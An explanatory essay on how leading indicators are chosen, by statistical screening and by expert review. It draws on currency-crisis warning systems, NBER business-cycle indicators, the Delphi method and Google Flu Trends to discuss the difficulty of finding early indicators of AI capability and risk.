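# Choosing leading indicators of AI capability and risk: statistical screening and expert review

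## What a leading indicator is and how one can be chosen

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before something else does, early enough to give useful warning. Economists popularized the idea. Eurostat's *Leading indicator* (2021), a glossary entry from the European Union's statistical office, gives share prices and the expectations of businesses and consumers as typical examples, since these tend to turn before the overall economy. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) want similar indicators for dangerous capabilities in AI models and for the harm people might do with them.

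The target is the event or quantity that people want advance notice of, such as a recession or a rise in damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks. The lead time is the interval between the indicator's signal and the target event. A false alarm is a signal that no target event follows within a set window. Analysts fix the window in advance because some recession will follow almost any signal if one waits long enough. Publication delays reduce the useful lead time, so a series that turns three months before a recession but is published three months late provides none.

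A coincident indicator changes at the same time as the target, and a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. Coincident indicators often define the target. The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* describes a coincident index that combines employment, production, income and sales. The organisation's leading index is supposed to forecast this coincident index.

Suppose the target is a sharp speed-up of AI research caused by AI systems themselves. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises the measurements that Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, would like to see, including the share of changes to an AI company's code that AI systems both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. That share could plausibly rise before research speeds up, which makes it a candidate leading indicator. Observed productivity inside the company would be a coincident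 indicator. Published scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which AI models are scored) could well lag, because companies choose when to publish, and Cotra points to a scenario in which the leading company keeps its best model to itself. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the target. For example, a published score on hacking tasks might lag the research speed-up but lead the damage that criminals do with the model after its release.

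Analysts find leading indicators in two main ways. In statistical screening, they apply a numerical rule to past data to choose among candidates, which can be data series, benchmarks, questions or milestones. In expert review, people who know the subject propose, accept, reject or reinterpret candidates.

### Statistical screening

The steps of screening are easy to see in research on currency crises, because other economists later repeated them one by one. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a system that monitors several economic series and issues a warning when one of them crosses a threshold.

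The first step is to define the target and date its past occurrences. Kaminsky and colleagues combined each month's fall in a currency with the fall in the country's foreign reserves, and counted a crisis whenever this index rose more than three standard deviations above its average. They found 72 crises in 20 countries. The dates can depend on the period the data cover. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison 2000), a re-examination from the US Federal Reserve, identified five Malaysian crises before April 1995. When Edison extended the data to 1999, only the 1997 crisis met the threshold. That crisis was so large that it raised the average and standard deviation used to set the threshold, and the earlier five no longer exceeded it.

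The next step is to choose candidate indicators. Kaminsky and colleagues chose 15 monthly series, including exports, share prices and interest rates, based on economic theory and the available data. As Berg and Pattillo (1999) point out in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, factors such as poor bank supervision are hard to quantify, so a possible cause of crises can be missing from the list before screening starts.

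The third step is to measure lead and fit. Kaminsky and colleagues set a 24-month window and looked for the threshold at which each series best separated the months before a crisis from the rest. They expressed thresholds as percentiles of each country's history. In Edison's version, export growth gives a signal when it falls into the lowest tenth of a country's record, which means a fall in exports of 4.5 percent in Thailand and 6.5 percent in Mexico.

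The analyst then keeps the candidates that did best, often giving the more reliable ones more weight in a combined index, and finally runs an out-of-sample test, which uses data that played no part in the choice. Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart did this in *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* (Institute for International Economics, 2000). They estimated their system on data from 1970 to 1995 and tested it on 1996 and 1997, when the Asian financial crisis broke out. Earlier work had mostly skipped the out-of-sample test. Berg and Pattillo warn that when there are few crises and many possible predictors, a search can produce spurious success within the sample. Google Flu Trends, which chose its search terms by correlation, later became a famous example of this danger.

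### Signals, events and the noise-to-signal ratio

Kaminsky and colleagues scored each candidate indicator by sorting every month into one of four cells, according to whether the indicator gave a signal and whether a crisis followed within the window. The table applies the same method to an invented indicator observed over 40 quarters, 8 of which precede an event.

| | Event follows within the window | No event follows |
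|---|---|---|
| Signal | A = 6 | B = 8 |
| No signal | C = 2 | D = 24 |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet quarters in which the indicator gave a false signal, B/(B+D), divided by the share of pre-event quarters in which it gave a correct one, A/(A+C). Here the shares are 8/32, or 0.25, and 6/8, or 0.75, so the ratio is about 0.33. A perfect indicator scores 0, and one that signals at random scores about 1. An indicator that scores 1 or higher does not help anticipate events.

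A ratio of 0.33 is good in the sense that the indicator carries information. An event follows 43 percent of quarters with a signal, compared with 8 percent of quarters without one and 20 percent of all quarters. But only 6 of the 14 signals are right, so someone who acts on every signal will act unnecessarily more often than not. This happens because quiet quarters outnumber pre-event quarters by four to one, so even a modest rate of false signals in quiet quarters produces more false signals than correct ones.

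When events are rarer, a smaller share of the indicator's signals is correct. If the two rates, and so the ratio of 0.33, stay the same but only 20 quarters in 1,000 precede an event, the indicator gives 15 correct signals and 245 false ones, so about 6 percent of its signals are right. A Banque de France working paper, also called *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (2000), uses Bayes' formula, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, to show that when events are rare, one has to choose to some extent between catching most crises and having few false alarms.

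Edison reprints the original results of Kaminsky and colleagues, and a selection shows how much the ranking depends on the yardstick.

| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises with at least one signal beforehand | Signals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate (deviation from trend) | 0.19 | 57% | 67% |
| Exports | 0.42 | 85% | 49% |
| Broad money relative to reserves | 0.48 | 80% | 46% |
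| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 89% | 34% |
| Imports | 1.16 | 54% | 26% |

The real exchange rate, a currency's value adjusted for inflation, has by far the lowest ratio but misses over two-fifths of the crises. Edison found the same pattern in her own larger sample. She explains that the currency stayed overvalued for a long time before some crises, producing a run of correct signals, but produced none before many others. The real interest rate caught the most crises but was wrong two times out of three. Which of the two is better depends on how harmful a missed crisis is compared with a false alarm, so the ratio alone is not enough to choose between them.

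All of these figures come from the data used to set the thresholds. Berg and Pattillo tested how the system would have done for someone using it just before the Asian crisis. They set the thresholds on data up to April 1995, combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis, and counted an alarm whenever that probability passed 25 percent. The system raised alarms for 25 percent of the pre-crisis observations, and 63 percent of its alarms were false. Their counts imply a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.6. This still beat guessing, since a crisis followed 37 percent of the observations with an alarm and 24 percent of those without an alarm. Two rival models gave no useful forecasts in the same test.

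### Expert review

The organisers of an expert review must decide who proposes candidates, who judges them, by which criteria, and how to combine the judgements. They may draw up the list themselves or ask a panel for it. The judges may be the people who proposed the candidates or a separate group with no stake in them. Sensible criteria include whether the candidate would change before the target and through what chain of events, whether it can be measured reliably and often, and whether someone could change the reading without changing the target. The organisation SaferAI used written criteria and expert checks to pick benchmarks as key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that serve as indirect evidence for a quantity in a risk model.

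The best-known procedure for combining experts' answers is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) is an early account of it. A facilitator sends the same questions to each expert separately. The experts reply with estimates and reasons, and the facilitator returns an anonymous summary of the group's answers. Each expert then revises or keeps their answer. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half of the group's answers has to defend it or reconsider. *The Delphi method*, a section of a forecasting textbook from OTexts, recommends 5 to 20 experts with varied backgrounds, and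 says that two or three rounds are usually enough and that the final forecast normally gives every expert equal weight.

The procedure is anonymous because the person who talks most in a meeting sways the group, and Dalkey (1969) observes in *The Delphi Method* that talking a lot has very little to do with knowing a lot. He tested the procedure in 1968 on 14 groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

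That is decent evidence about students estimating facts that the experimenters could look up, but it is less certain how far it applies to experts judging the future. An earlier paper, *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968), reports that answers converge mostly between the first and second rounds. But a group can converge on a wrong answer, and Dalkey notes that a group holds at least as much misinformation as one person. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), another RAND publication, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The method is still widely used, especially in medicine, according to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), which lists both forecasting and ranking policy issues among its uses. Choosing indicators resembles ranking policy issues, where the right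 answer can't be looked up.

Expert judgement without any such structure did badly in the field that Kaminsky and colleagues studied. The Institute for International Economics book records that Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest credit-rating agencies, made almost no downgrades of the worst-hit Asian countries in the 18 months before the crisis. It also quotes an outside evaluation which found that the International Monetary Fund had largely missed these countries' weaknesses, except in Thailand. This was partly due to bad data, which would have misled a statistical rule as well. Another explanation, which applies only to people and institutions, is that an agency that sees a crisis coming may keep quiet for fear of setting it off.

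The two ways of choosing overlap in practice. The 15 series that Kaminsky and colleagues screened were on the list because economists had reasons to include them.

### Correlation, prediction and cause

People often confuse three claims about an indicator. It correlates with the target if the two moved together in the data at hand, with the indicator ahead. It predicts the target if a rule fixed beforehand still works on new data. It is a cause of the target if changing what it measures would change the target. The table of real exchange rates and exports supports the first claim, and Berg and Pattillo's test bears on the second. Neither establishes the third, which requires an experiment or a well-supported account of the mechanism.

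An indicator can predict an event without causing it. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the weather, but forcing the needle back up would not prevent the storm. A cause can also be useless as an indicator. Weak bank supervision, for example, may help cause currency crises, but it can't be used to predict them if no one can measure it month by month.

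An indicator only needs to predict an outcome if its user wants early warning and won't try to change the indicator. Whether it also causes the outcome matters once people act on the reading. Low foreign reserves plausibly help cause a currency crisis, because a government without reserves cannot defend its currency. But the indicator is the published figure, and before 1997 Thailand's figure looked healthier than its usable reserves because the government had committed large sums in the forward exchange market. The better published figure did not protect the currency. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to refuse the questions in a biology benchmark lowers its score but may leave its dangerous knowledge in place.

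The difference also matters when conditions change, because a correlation produced by some third factor can end when that factor does. Publishing the indicator also changes conditions. Berg and Pattillo note that governments may respond to a warning and avert the crisis, so a system that worked at first stops working once it is public. The warning would then be recorded as a false alarm even though it had helped prevent a crisis. They also note that if investors all watch one variable, a bad reading could cause a crisis that would not otherwise have happened.

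### Why AI is a hard case

Kaminsky and colleagues had 72 crises, but Berg and Pattillo thought even that number was small enough to make chance findings a serious danger. The gravest harms that people fear from AI, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, have never happened, so cells A and C of the table are both zero. The noise-to-signal ratio is then undefined, no matter how many candidate indicators one collects.

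Lesser harms do occur, but they are poorly counted. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) reports that the second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, found limited systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are for the vast majority of risks. The safety report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It is therefore hard to date the outcomes an indicator should predict, and benchmark results, the most plentiful candidate indicators, have an uncertain link to those outcomes.

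The number of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, is also small. A few companies build them using similar methods and overlapping training data, so ten models provide far fewer than ten independent observations. Cotra notes that scores on benchmarks tend to reach the maximum and new benchmarks then replace them, which leaves many short series and few long ones. She suggests that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. This would remove the gaps that depend on release dates, but a relationship found in older models might still not hold for a new generation. Similarly, in currency research, Berg and Pattillo doubt that a model estimated on countries with closed capital markets would work once money could move freely.

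Expert review doesn't need past outcomes, which is much of its appeal for AI. But AI has so few outcomes that experts seldom find out whether they were right, so it is hard to tell good judges of indicators from merely confident ones. Evidence on how well either method works has to come largely from fields with recorded outcomes: recessions, flu seasons, deaths from pneumonia, and the later lives of children in a long survey. Economists have the longest experience, having screened data series for the business cycle since 1938.

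## Business-cycle indicators: screening hundreds of economic series since 1938

In 1937 the US economy fell into a steep recession after four years of recovery from the Great Depression. The Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, which statistical series would best show when the recession was ending. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns answered in six weeks, according to *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* (Moore, 1979). They could work that fast because the bureau had been collecting data on business cycles, the alternating expansions and contractions of the whole economy, since the 1920s.

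### From 487 series to 21

In *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, Mitchell and Burns (1938) began with 487 monthly or quarterly US series. They wanted indicators of revivals, the points where contractions end and expansions begin, so they first had to date past revivals. They read old trade and financial periodicals to learn what people thought of business conditions at the time, checked those opinions against the available statistics, and picked a tentative month for each revival. They then removed seasonal variation from each series, marked its low points, and looked at where the low points of different series clustered. If a cluster suggested a different month, they revised the date.

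This method is somewhat circular, since the candidate series helped set the dates that Mitchell and Burns used to judge them. It also slightly favours leading indicators, because when the economy had two low points close together and the choice was doubtful, they took the later one. They acknowledged that this produced more leads than lags.

Mitchell and Burns then kept the series that showed the same timing in at least two-thirds of the revivals they covered: turning up before the economy did, after it, or within three months of it either way. They accepted late series because a series that reliably turns late can still confirm that a revival has happened. Seventy-one series of reasonably general interest passed, a few of them only because Mitchell and Burns relaxed the rule slightly.

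To shorten the list further, they compared the 71 series with an ideal indicator, which would have five properties:

- It would cover at least half a century, and so a variety of conditions.
- It would lead every revival by the same interval, preferably three or six months, and every recession by a fixed interval too.
- It would move smoothly, so that every change of direction meant a turn in the economy.
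- Its swings would be large enough to recognise easily and would give some idea of the size of the coming change.
- Its relation to general business would give good reason to expect it to behave in future as it had in the past.

No series had all five. Mitchell and Burns turned these properties into eleven more specific factors, such as the length of the average lead and the number of revivals covered. They weighed the factors by judgement, without set weights, and published notes on the strengths and defects of each series they chose. *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals and Recessions* (Moore, 1961), a reprint of a 1950 study, counts 21 series on the final list. Five of them show how varied the choices were.

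| Series | Average lead at revivals | Business cycles covered | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts of failed businesses (inverted) | 9 months | 12 | Very erratic |
| Dow-Jones industrial share prices | 7 months | 10 | Lead varied from 0 to 18 months |
| Inner tube production | 6 months | 3 | Short record |
| Pig iron production | 3 months | 15 | Less reliable after 1914 |
| Factory employment | None | 5 | Short record |

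Factory employment gave no advance notice, but it always turned within two months of the revival, so it was good for confirming one.

The short records were a more serious problem than the table suggests. Many of the series in the 1938 study covered only five revivals, and a series that covered six needed to lead at only four of them to pass. Geoffrey Moore, who took over this work at the NBER, calculated how likely such records were by luck. Moore (1950), in *Criteria for Selecting Indicators*, put the probability of four or more leads in six turns at about 22 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for 14 or more in 21, although both records are exactly two-thirds. On his figures, a hundred series with no real tendency to lead, each covering six revivals, would produce about 22 apparent leading indicators. The calculation is rough because it treats each turn as independent of the last. Moore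 used probabilities of this kind instead of the two-thirds rule when he drew up a new list in 1950.

Mitchell and Burns wrote that their list was "not an automatic guide", and one of their examples shows why using it still required judgement. Building permits rose very sharply in the spring of 1929, but the rise came entirely from New York City, where builders were rushing to file plans before a new law restricted the height of apartment houses. Without New York, permits fell considerably. No smoothing formula would have revealed this, but someone who knew about the law and looked at the figures city by city could see that the rise was not a sign of a stronger economy.

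Mitchell and Burns also described a large false alarm in the autumn of 1932, when many of their most trustworthy indicators turned upward together. The indicators then fell back, and the economy reached a new low in March 1933. Using many indicators did not prevent the false alarm because a real but temporary improvement moved most of them at once. Mitchell and Burns knew of no certain way to tell such a false start from a lasting revival as it began.

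The first new data came almost immediately, when the economy revived in June 1938. Moore found that the 21 series had turned fairly close together in the few months before. However, the order in which they turned only roughly matched their past averages, and eight had gone through a contraction between 1933 and 1935 that did not correspond to any recession.

### Scoring 122 series in 1967

By the 1960s the NBER had revised its list twice, and it wanted a method that other people could check. Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, scored 122 series out of 100 on each of six criteria, then averaged the scores, giving two of the criteria half weight. Their worked example is new orders for durable goods, such as machinery and cars.

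| Criterion | Question | Weight | Score for durable goods orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | Does the series represent an important part of the business cycle, and how broadly? | 20% | 75 |
| Statistical adequacy | How good is the data collection, and how long is the record? | 20% | 72 |
| Conformity | Did the series rise in expansions and fall in contractions? | 20% | 88 |
| Timing | How consistently did it lead, coincide or lag? | 20% | 84 |
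| Currency | How soon do new figures come out? | 10% | 80 |
| Smoothness | Does a change of direction usually mean a real turn? | 10% | 60 |

The weighted average of 78 was high, since the average series scored 62 and only four scored 80 or more. The timing score of 84 reflected a median lead of eight months at peaks and two months at troughs, but the leads at peaks varied so much that the series received no points for regularity there. Such a defect matters to anyone who wants to know when a recession will start, but a total score can hide it, so Moore and Shiskin thought the detailed scores were more informative.

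They called economic significance the *sine qua non*, or essential requirement, for an indicator. In their view, a series with an excellent record deserved much weight only if it measured an activity with a key role in the business cycle. A lead without an explanation might be luck, but if economists understand why a series leads, they have some reason to expect it to keep leading. They also thought that if an activity was supposed to be important in theory but had a poor record, one might question the theory.

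Economic significance was very hard to score. Moore and Shiskin tried and rejected several schemes, including one based on each series' role in different theories of the business cycle. They settled on 75 points for series that covered a broad part of the economy and 50 for narrower ones, and admitted that these levels were arbitrary. Because the criterion had a weight of 20 percent, the difference could change the final score by at most five points. So although they considered the criterion indispensable, it did little to separate the 122 candidates. It had more effect earlier, when the candidates were chosen, since they would not have considered a series they thought economically insignificant.

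As a partial test of the system, they scored an artificial series made from random numbers, using four different starting dates. The series scored 0 for conformity every time, and for timing it scored 0 three times and 26 once. This suggests that a typical random series would score poorly. It is weaker evidence of how the best of several hundred random series would score, which is the relevant comparison when people have searched hundreds of candidates.

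Moore and Shiskin did not choose series by score alone. They considered the weights too arbitrary, and they wanted to use evidence from closely related series, which the scores left out because each series was scored separately.

Unemployment among married men shows why evidence from related series mattered. Unemployment rises when business gets worse, so Moore and Shiskin inverted the series before comparing it with the economy. The inverted series had peaked an average of 15 months before the economy did, but the figures began only in 1954 and covered just two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. The unemployment rate for all workers, which had a much longer record, also tended to lead, but typically by about four months. This supported their conclusion that the lead for married men was probably real, but they thought it was probably closer to four months than to 15. Someone who relied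 on the 15-month average might have expected almost a year more to prepare than they would get.

Another reason not to take the top scorers is that they may all measure much the same thing. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, explains that the people who chose components for the official indexes wanted series with the right timing from every major part of the economy, and sometimes accepted lower scores to get them. Different recessions have different causes, so an indicator that works well before one may fail before the next.

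Moore and Shiskin acknowledged that an explicit scoring system may only move some of the judgement from the final choice to an earlier stage, where its effects are harder to see. Someone still has to decide which series to consider, what counts as significant and how much weight to give each criterion. When Zarnowitz and Charlotte Boschan revised the system in 1975, they cut the weights of economic significance, statistical adequacy and conformity from a fifth each to a sixth each. Zarnowitz calls the evaluation of economic significance "inevitably subjective". But explicit scores let other people see these decisions and dispute them. Moore and Shiskin guessed that other investigators would arrive at fairly similar scores, but they didn't test this.

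### Koopmans and "measurement without theory"

The best-known objection to the NBER's approach predates the scoring system. In *Measurement Without Theory* (1947), the economist Tjalling Koopmans reviewed *Measuring Business Cycles*, a book in which Burns and Mitchell had set out their methods in full. He criticised the whole research programme, which had produced the list of indicators as a by-product. His argument has three premises, some of which are more damaging to a leading indicator than others.

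Koopmans's first premise is that choosing what to measure requires a theory. An economy produces an unlimited number of possible series, so people who choose some of them must have ideas about which ones matter, and nobody can examine those ideas unless they are stated. This seems right, and Moore and Shiskin largely conceded it by making economic significance a criterion. But they noted that economists had no agreed theory of the business cycle. Without one, Moore and Shiskin could require that each indicator have some rational explanation, but they could not derive the list from a theory.

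The second premise is that policymakers need to know what would happen if they changed something, and that they can't learn this from past movements alone. Koopmans wanted equations describing how consumers, firms and others behave, because a change in policy could alter the behaviour that produced the old pattern. The objection matters less to people who only want a warning, but they still have reason to worry about whether the pattern will continue. Auerbach (1981), in *The Index of Leading Indicators*, suggests that some relationships are less exposed to this problem. A builder gets a permit before starting a house, and it is hard to imagine a realistic policy that would change that order. Auerbach doubts that the same is true of many of the other indicators.

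Koopmans's third premise is that judging whether an average lead is more than luck requires a model of how chance affects the data, which in turn depends on assumptions about the economy. Economic series depend on one another and on their own past values, so simple counts of leads and lags overstate the independent evidence. Moore's 1950 probabilities partly addressed this problem, but he conceded that their assumptions were open to question.

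Koopmans concluded from these premises that measurement without theory was of limited use for explaining business cycles or guiding policy. Even if he was right, the indicators could still forecast, and one can test whether they do.

Auerbach carried out such a test on the US Commerce Department's official index of leading indicators, which combined twelve series into one number. Zarnowitz gives several reasons for combining series: some indicators work when others fail, errors in separate series partly cancel out, and the combination is much smoother than most of its components. Government statisticians weighted each series by its score on the six criteria and updated the weights regularly. Auerbach found that all the weights lay between 0.93 and 1.08. When he replaced them with equal weights, the monthly changes in the new index had a correlation of 1.000 with those in the official index.

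He then tested whether adding the index improved forecasts of monthly changes in unemployment and industrial production that were based on their own past values. In data from 1949 to 1977 it clearly did. To see whether better weights existed, he also let a statistical procedure choose the best-fitting ones. These fitted the past data significantly better for unemployment but not for industrial production, and some of them were negative.

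The out-of-sample test reversed the ranking. Auerbach estimated the equations on data up to October 1973 and used them to forecast the next four years, which included what was then the worst recession since the Second World War. He allowed a three-month delay because the figures take time to come out. The table shows his results for the longer estimation period as relative errors, where 100 is the error of the forecast that used no index.

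| Information used in the forecast | Error for unemployment | Error for industrial production |
|---|---|---|
| Past values of the target only | 100 | 100 |
| Official index added | 87 | 74 |
| Index with statistically estimated weights added | 94 | 80 |
| Equal-weight index of six individually useful series added | 102 | 87 |

The estimated weights partly reflected chance patterns in the earlier period. Auerbach also found that relationships based on these weights changed significantly between the first and second halves of his data, while those based on the official index were stable. Psychologists have found similar advantages for equal weights in predicting human outcomes.

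The last row shows the risk of screening candidates one at a time. An earlier study by Salih Neftci had found that only six of the eleven components he tested were significantly helpful individually, but the index of those six did worse than the full index for both targets. A series that adds little on its own can still be useful if it works in conditions where the others fail.

Auerbach's results are good evidence that the index has predictive value. They are a weaker answer to Koopmans's point about policy, and they do not show how well the NBER chose the twelve series, since Auerbach did not compare them with other series. The test also covers only one recession, and when the index took its form in 1975, the people who chose its components had already seen most of that recession, although they based their scores on data up to 1970.

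### How the indicators did on new data

The list that Moore published in 1950 allows a longer test. He chose its 21 series using data up to 1938, so the six recessions between 1948 and 1975 played no part in his choice. In his 1979 review, Moore checked whether the series still led, roughly coincided with or lagged the business cycle as he had classified them. Before 1938, 77 percent of their turns had matched their class, and after 1948, 75 percent did. He had to replace six of the series with closely related ones, which leaves some room for hindsight, but the result is still impressive.

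The leading series performed less well as a warning of recessions. Moore combined the eight leading series from the 1950 list into an index, which turned down before five of the six recessions, with leads of four to 16 months. In 1973 it turned down four months after the recession had begun. It also fell in 1951, 1962 and 1966, when growth slowed but no recession followed. Three of its nine declines were therefore false alarms about recessions, although they correctly signaled slowdowns.

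Some indicators also became less reliable over time. Inner tube production was a sensitive measure of car sales and tyre repairs until manufacturers introduced the tubeless tyre. Inflation kept some series measured in current prices rising through mild recessions. Moore also pointed out that some of the best performers in any sample did well by luck and will probably do worse in the next one.

Another problem with nearly all such tests is that they use today's version of the data. A forecaster in 1970 had only the first estimates, which statistical agencies often revised for months. The agencies also changed the index itself. In 1979, for example, the Commerce Department replaced one measure of the money supply with another because the old one had behaved erratically. If analysts calculate the new index for earlier years, its record looks better than that of the index forecasters had at the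 time. Auerbach used the older version for this reason.

In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (1991), Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested the index using only the version a forecaster could have had in each past month, and re-estimated their equations as new data came in. The index predicted industrial production substantially less well than it had seemed to with revised data. This is probably the most important qualification to the favourable results, because an early warning has to work with preliminary figures.

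In the late 1980s the economists James Stock and Mark Watson used a more rigorous statistical method to select indicators. They screened a few hundred series and chose a small set that together gave the best forecasts of economic activity. From these they calculated the probability that the economy would be in recession six months later. The resulting index failed to predict the next recession, which began in July 1990.

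In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (1993), Stock and Watson traced their index's failure to predict the 1990 recession mainly to the series they had chosen. The index relied heavily on differences between interest rates, which had given good warning of earlier recessions but gave little in 1990. Some indicators they had left out, such as share prices and consumer expectations, did weaken. A careful search can therefore select the best predictors of the last few recessions and still fail to predict the next one. Experts would not necessarily have chosen better, as many professional forecasters also missed the 1990 recession.

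### The recession signal of 2022 to 2024

The Conference Board, a business research organisation, took over the official index from the Commerce Department in 1995. The index now has ten components, including building permits, share prices, new claims for unemployment insurance and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The Conference Board adjusts the components so that the most volatile ones don't dominate, rather than weighting them by their scores as the index used to. This has much the same effect as the equal weights Auerbach tested.

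The index fell month after month for almost two years from the spring of 2022. It had hardly ever fallen for so long outside a recession, and the Conference Board repeatedly forecast a US recession. But employment and output kept growing through 2023, and in February 2024 the Conference Board announced that the index no longer signalled a recession. No recession had occurred, and the false alarm was costly for any firm that had put off hiring or investment because of it.

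A plausible explanation is that the index gives a lot of weight to manufacturing, which supplies four of its ten components. After the pandemic, people moved their spending from goods back to services, so factory orders weakened while the rest of the economy held up. Interest rates also rose quickly, but many households and firms had savings or fixed-rate loans taken out when rates were low, so the increase hurt them less than usual. In 1967, Moore and Shiskin preferred sectors like manufacturing to services because service industries contributed little to business cycles. They also warned that narrow series were more exposed to changes in technology and consumer tastes.

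The Conference Board still publishes the index monthly in 2026, and people still follow it as a warning of recession, but the Board doesn't treat its signal as decisive. For several months in mid-2025 the index again met the Board's statistical criteria for a recession signal. This time the Board's economists overruled the signal and forecast slower growth without a recession, a use of judgement that Mitchell and Burns would have allowed.

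## Google Flu Trends: search terms chosen by correlation

Seventy years after Mitchell and Burns chose their indicators from 487 series, engineers at Google chose theirs from 50 million search terms. They wanted to estimate flu levels in the United States without waiting for the official figures, and they expected people with flu to search for information about their symptoms. In November 2008 the company launched Google Flu Trends, a website that turned the volume of certain searches into weekly estimates of flu activity.

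Google Flu Trends estimated the percentage of doctor visits in which the patient had an influenza-like illness, roughly a fever with a cough or sore throat. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects this figure from a network of doctors and publishes it one to two weeks late. Other infections cause the same symptoms, so the figure does not necessarily follow actual flu infections, as Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) note in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*. Google's engineers considered using searches to predict later illness, but instead matched each week's searches with the same week's illness. Searches were therefore a coincident indicator, and their lead time came entirely from the CDC's publication delay.

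### How Google chose 45 terms

The engineers counted weekly searches in each state for each of the 50 million most common search terms, starting in 2003. They divided each count by the state's total searches that week, so that increasing use of Google would not look like a rise in flu.

The researchers tested each search term on its own in each of the CDC's nine regions. They fitted a simple equation to three-quarters of 128 weeks of flu data and measured how well its estimates correlated with the remaining quarter. They repeated this until each quarter had served as the test, then ranked the terms by their average correlation across all regions. Finally, they added up the searches for different numbers of top-ranked terms and found that the top 45 gave the best fit.

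The engineers deliberately used no knowledge of flu in this search. One of them, Rajan Patel, explained in an article from the New York Academy of Sciences that if they had guessed at terms, they could have missed useful ones. They also thought that if the best terms had nothing to do with flu, this would be evidence that the method did not work. All 45 of the best terms appeared to be related to flu, but the top 100 included terms such as "high school basketball", whose US season coincides with flu season.

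The engineers chose the search terms using official figures for 2003 to 2007, and the combined searches had an average correlation of 0.90 with those figures. They kept 42 later weeks separate for an out-of-sample test, in which the correlation was 0.97. This was a more careful test than most of the early work on currency crises had included. However, the 42 weeks covered only one flu season, an ordinary winter one.

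### The failures of 2009 and 2011 to 2013

In spring 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, spread from Mexico to the United States. Olson, Konty and colleagues calculated that Google Flu Trends picked up only about 3 percent of the extra illness that doctors saw nationally in this first wave (*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, 2013). In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3 percent of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4 percent.

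Google updated the model in September 2009 using data from the first months of the pandemic. The new version used about 160 search terms and tracked the larger autumn wave well. But *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that, starting in August 2011, the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The model overestimated flu by more than 50 percent in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the following season its estimate was more than double the official figure.

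The table shows Olson and colleagues' figures for three waves. R² is the square of the correlation, so 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

| Wave | Official peak | Google's peak | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (original model) | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.91 |
| Autumn 2009 (updated model) | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.98 |
| Winter 2012–13 (updated model) | 6.1% | 10.6% | 0.90 |

The correlations stayed high even when the estimates were badly wrong, because correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, not whether they reach the same level. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, note that predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. The high correlation for spring 2009 also depends on two weeks of intense media coverage. When Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), a team from Google and the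 CDC, left out those weeks in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, the correlation for the first wave was only 0.29.

Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015.

### Chance matches among many candidates

Lazer and colleagues think Google tested so many search terms that it was likely to find some that matched the flu data but had no real connection to flu.

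Suppose an analyst compares 20 independent observations of a target with an unrelated candidate indicator. The correlation r will rarely be exactly zero. If the data are roughly normal, then t = r × √(18 / (1 − r²)) follows Student's t distribution with 18 degrees of freedom. For r = 0.68, t ≈ 3.9, and a value at least that far from zero occurs about once in 1,000 tries.

A correlation of 0.68 would therefore be fairly strong evidence for a candidate the analyst had picked beforehand. But an analyst who tests 1,000 unrelated candidates should expect about one correlation of that size. If the candidates are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. With 50 million unrelated candidates, about 50,000 would have correlations above 0.68 in size, and about three would have correlations above 0.9.

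Trying different lead times makes the problem worse. The review *Influenza surveillance systems using traditional and alternative sources of data* describes a study of Chinese searches in which some terms matched flu cases best at a lag of one, two or three months. An analyst who tries each of 1,000 terms at those three lags and at no lag has tested 4,000 candidates.

Google had far more than 20 observations, which should have helped a lot. If its 128 weeks had been independent, even the best of 50 million unrelated terms would probably not have reached a correlation of 0.5. But one week's flu is much like the last week's, and flu rises every winter, so 128 weeks from four winters contain much less information than 128 independent observations. (AI researchers have a similar problem, since there are few models and many of them are alike.)

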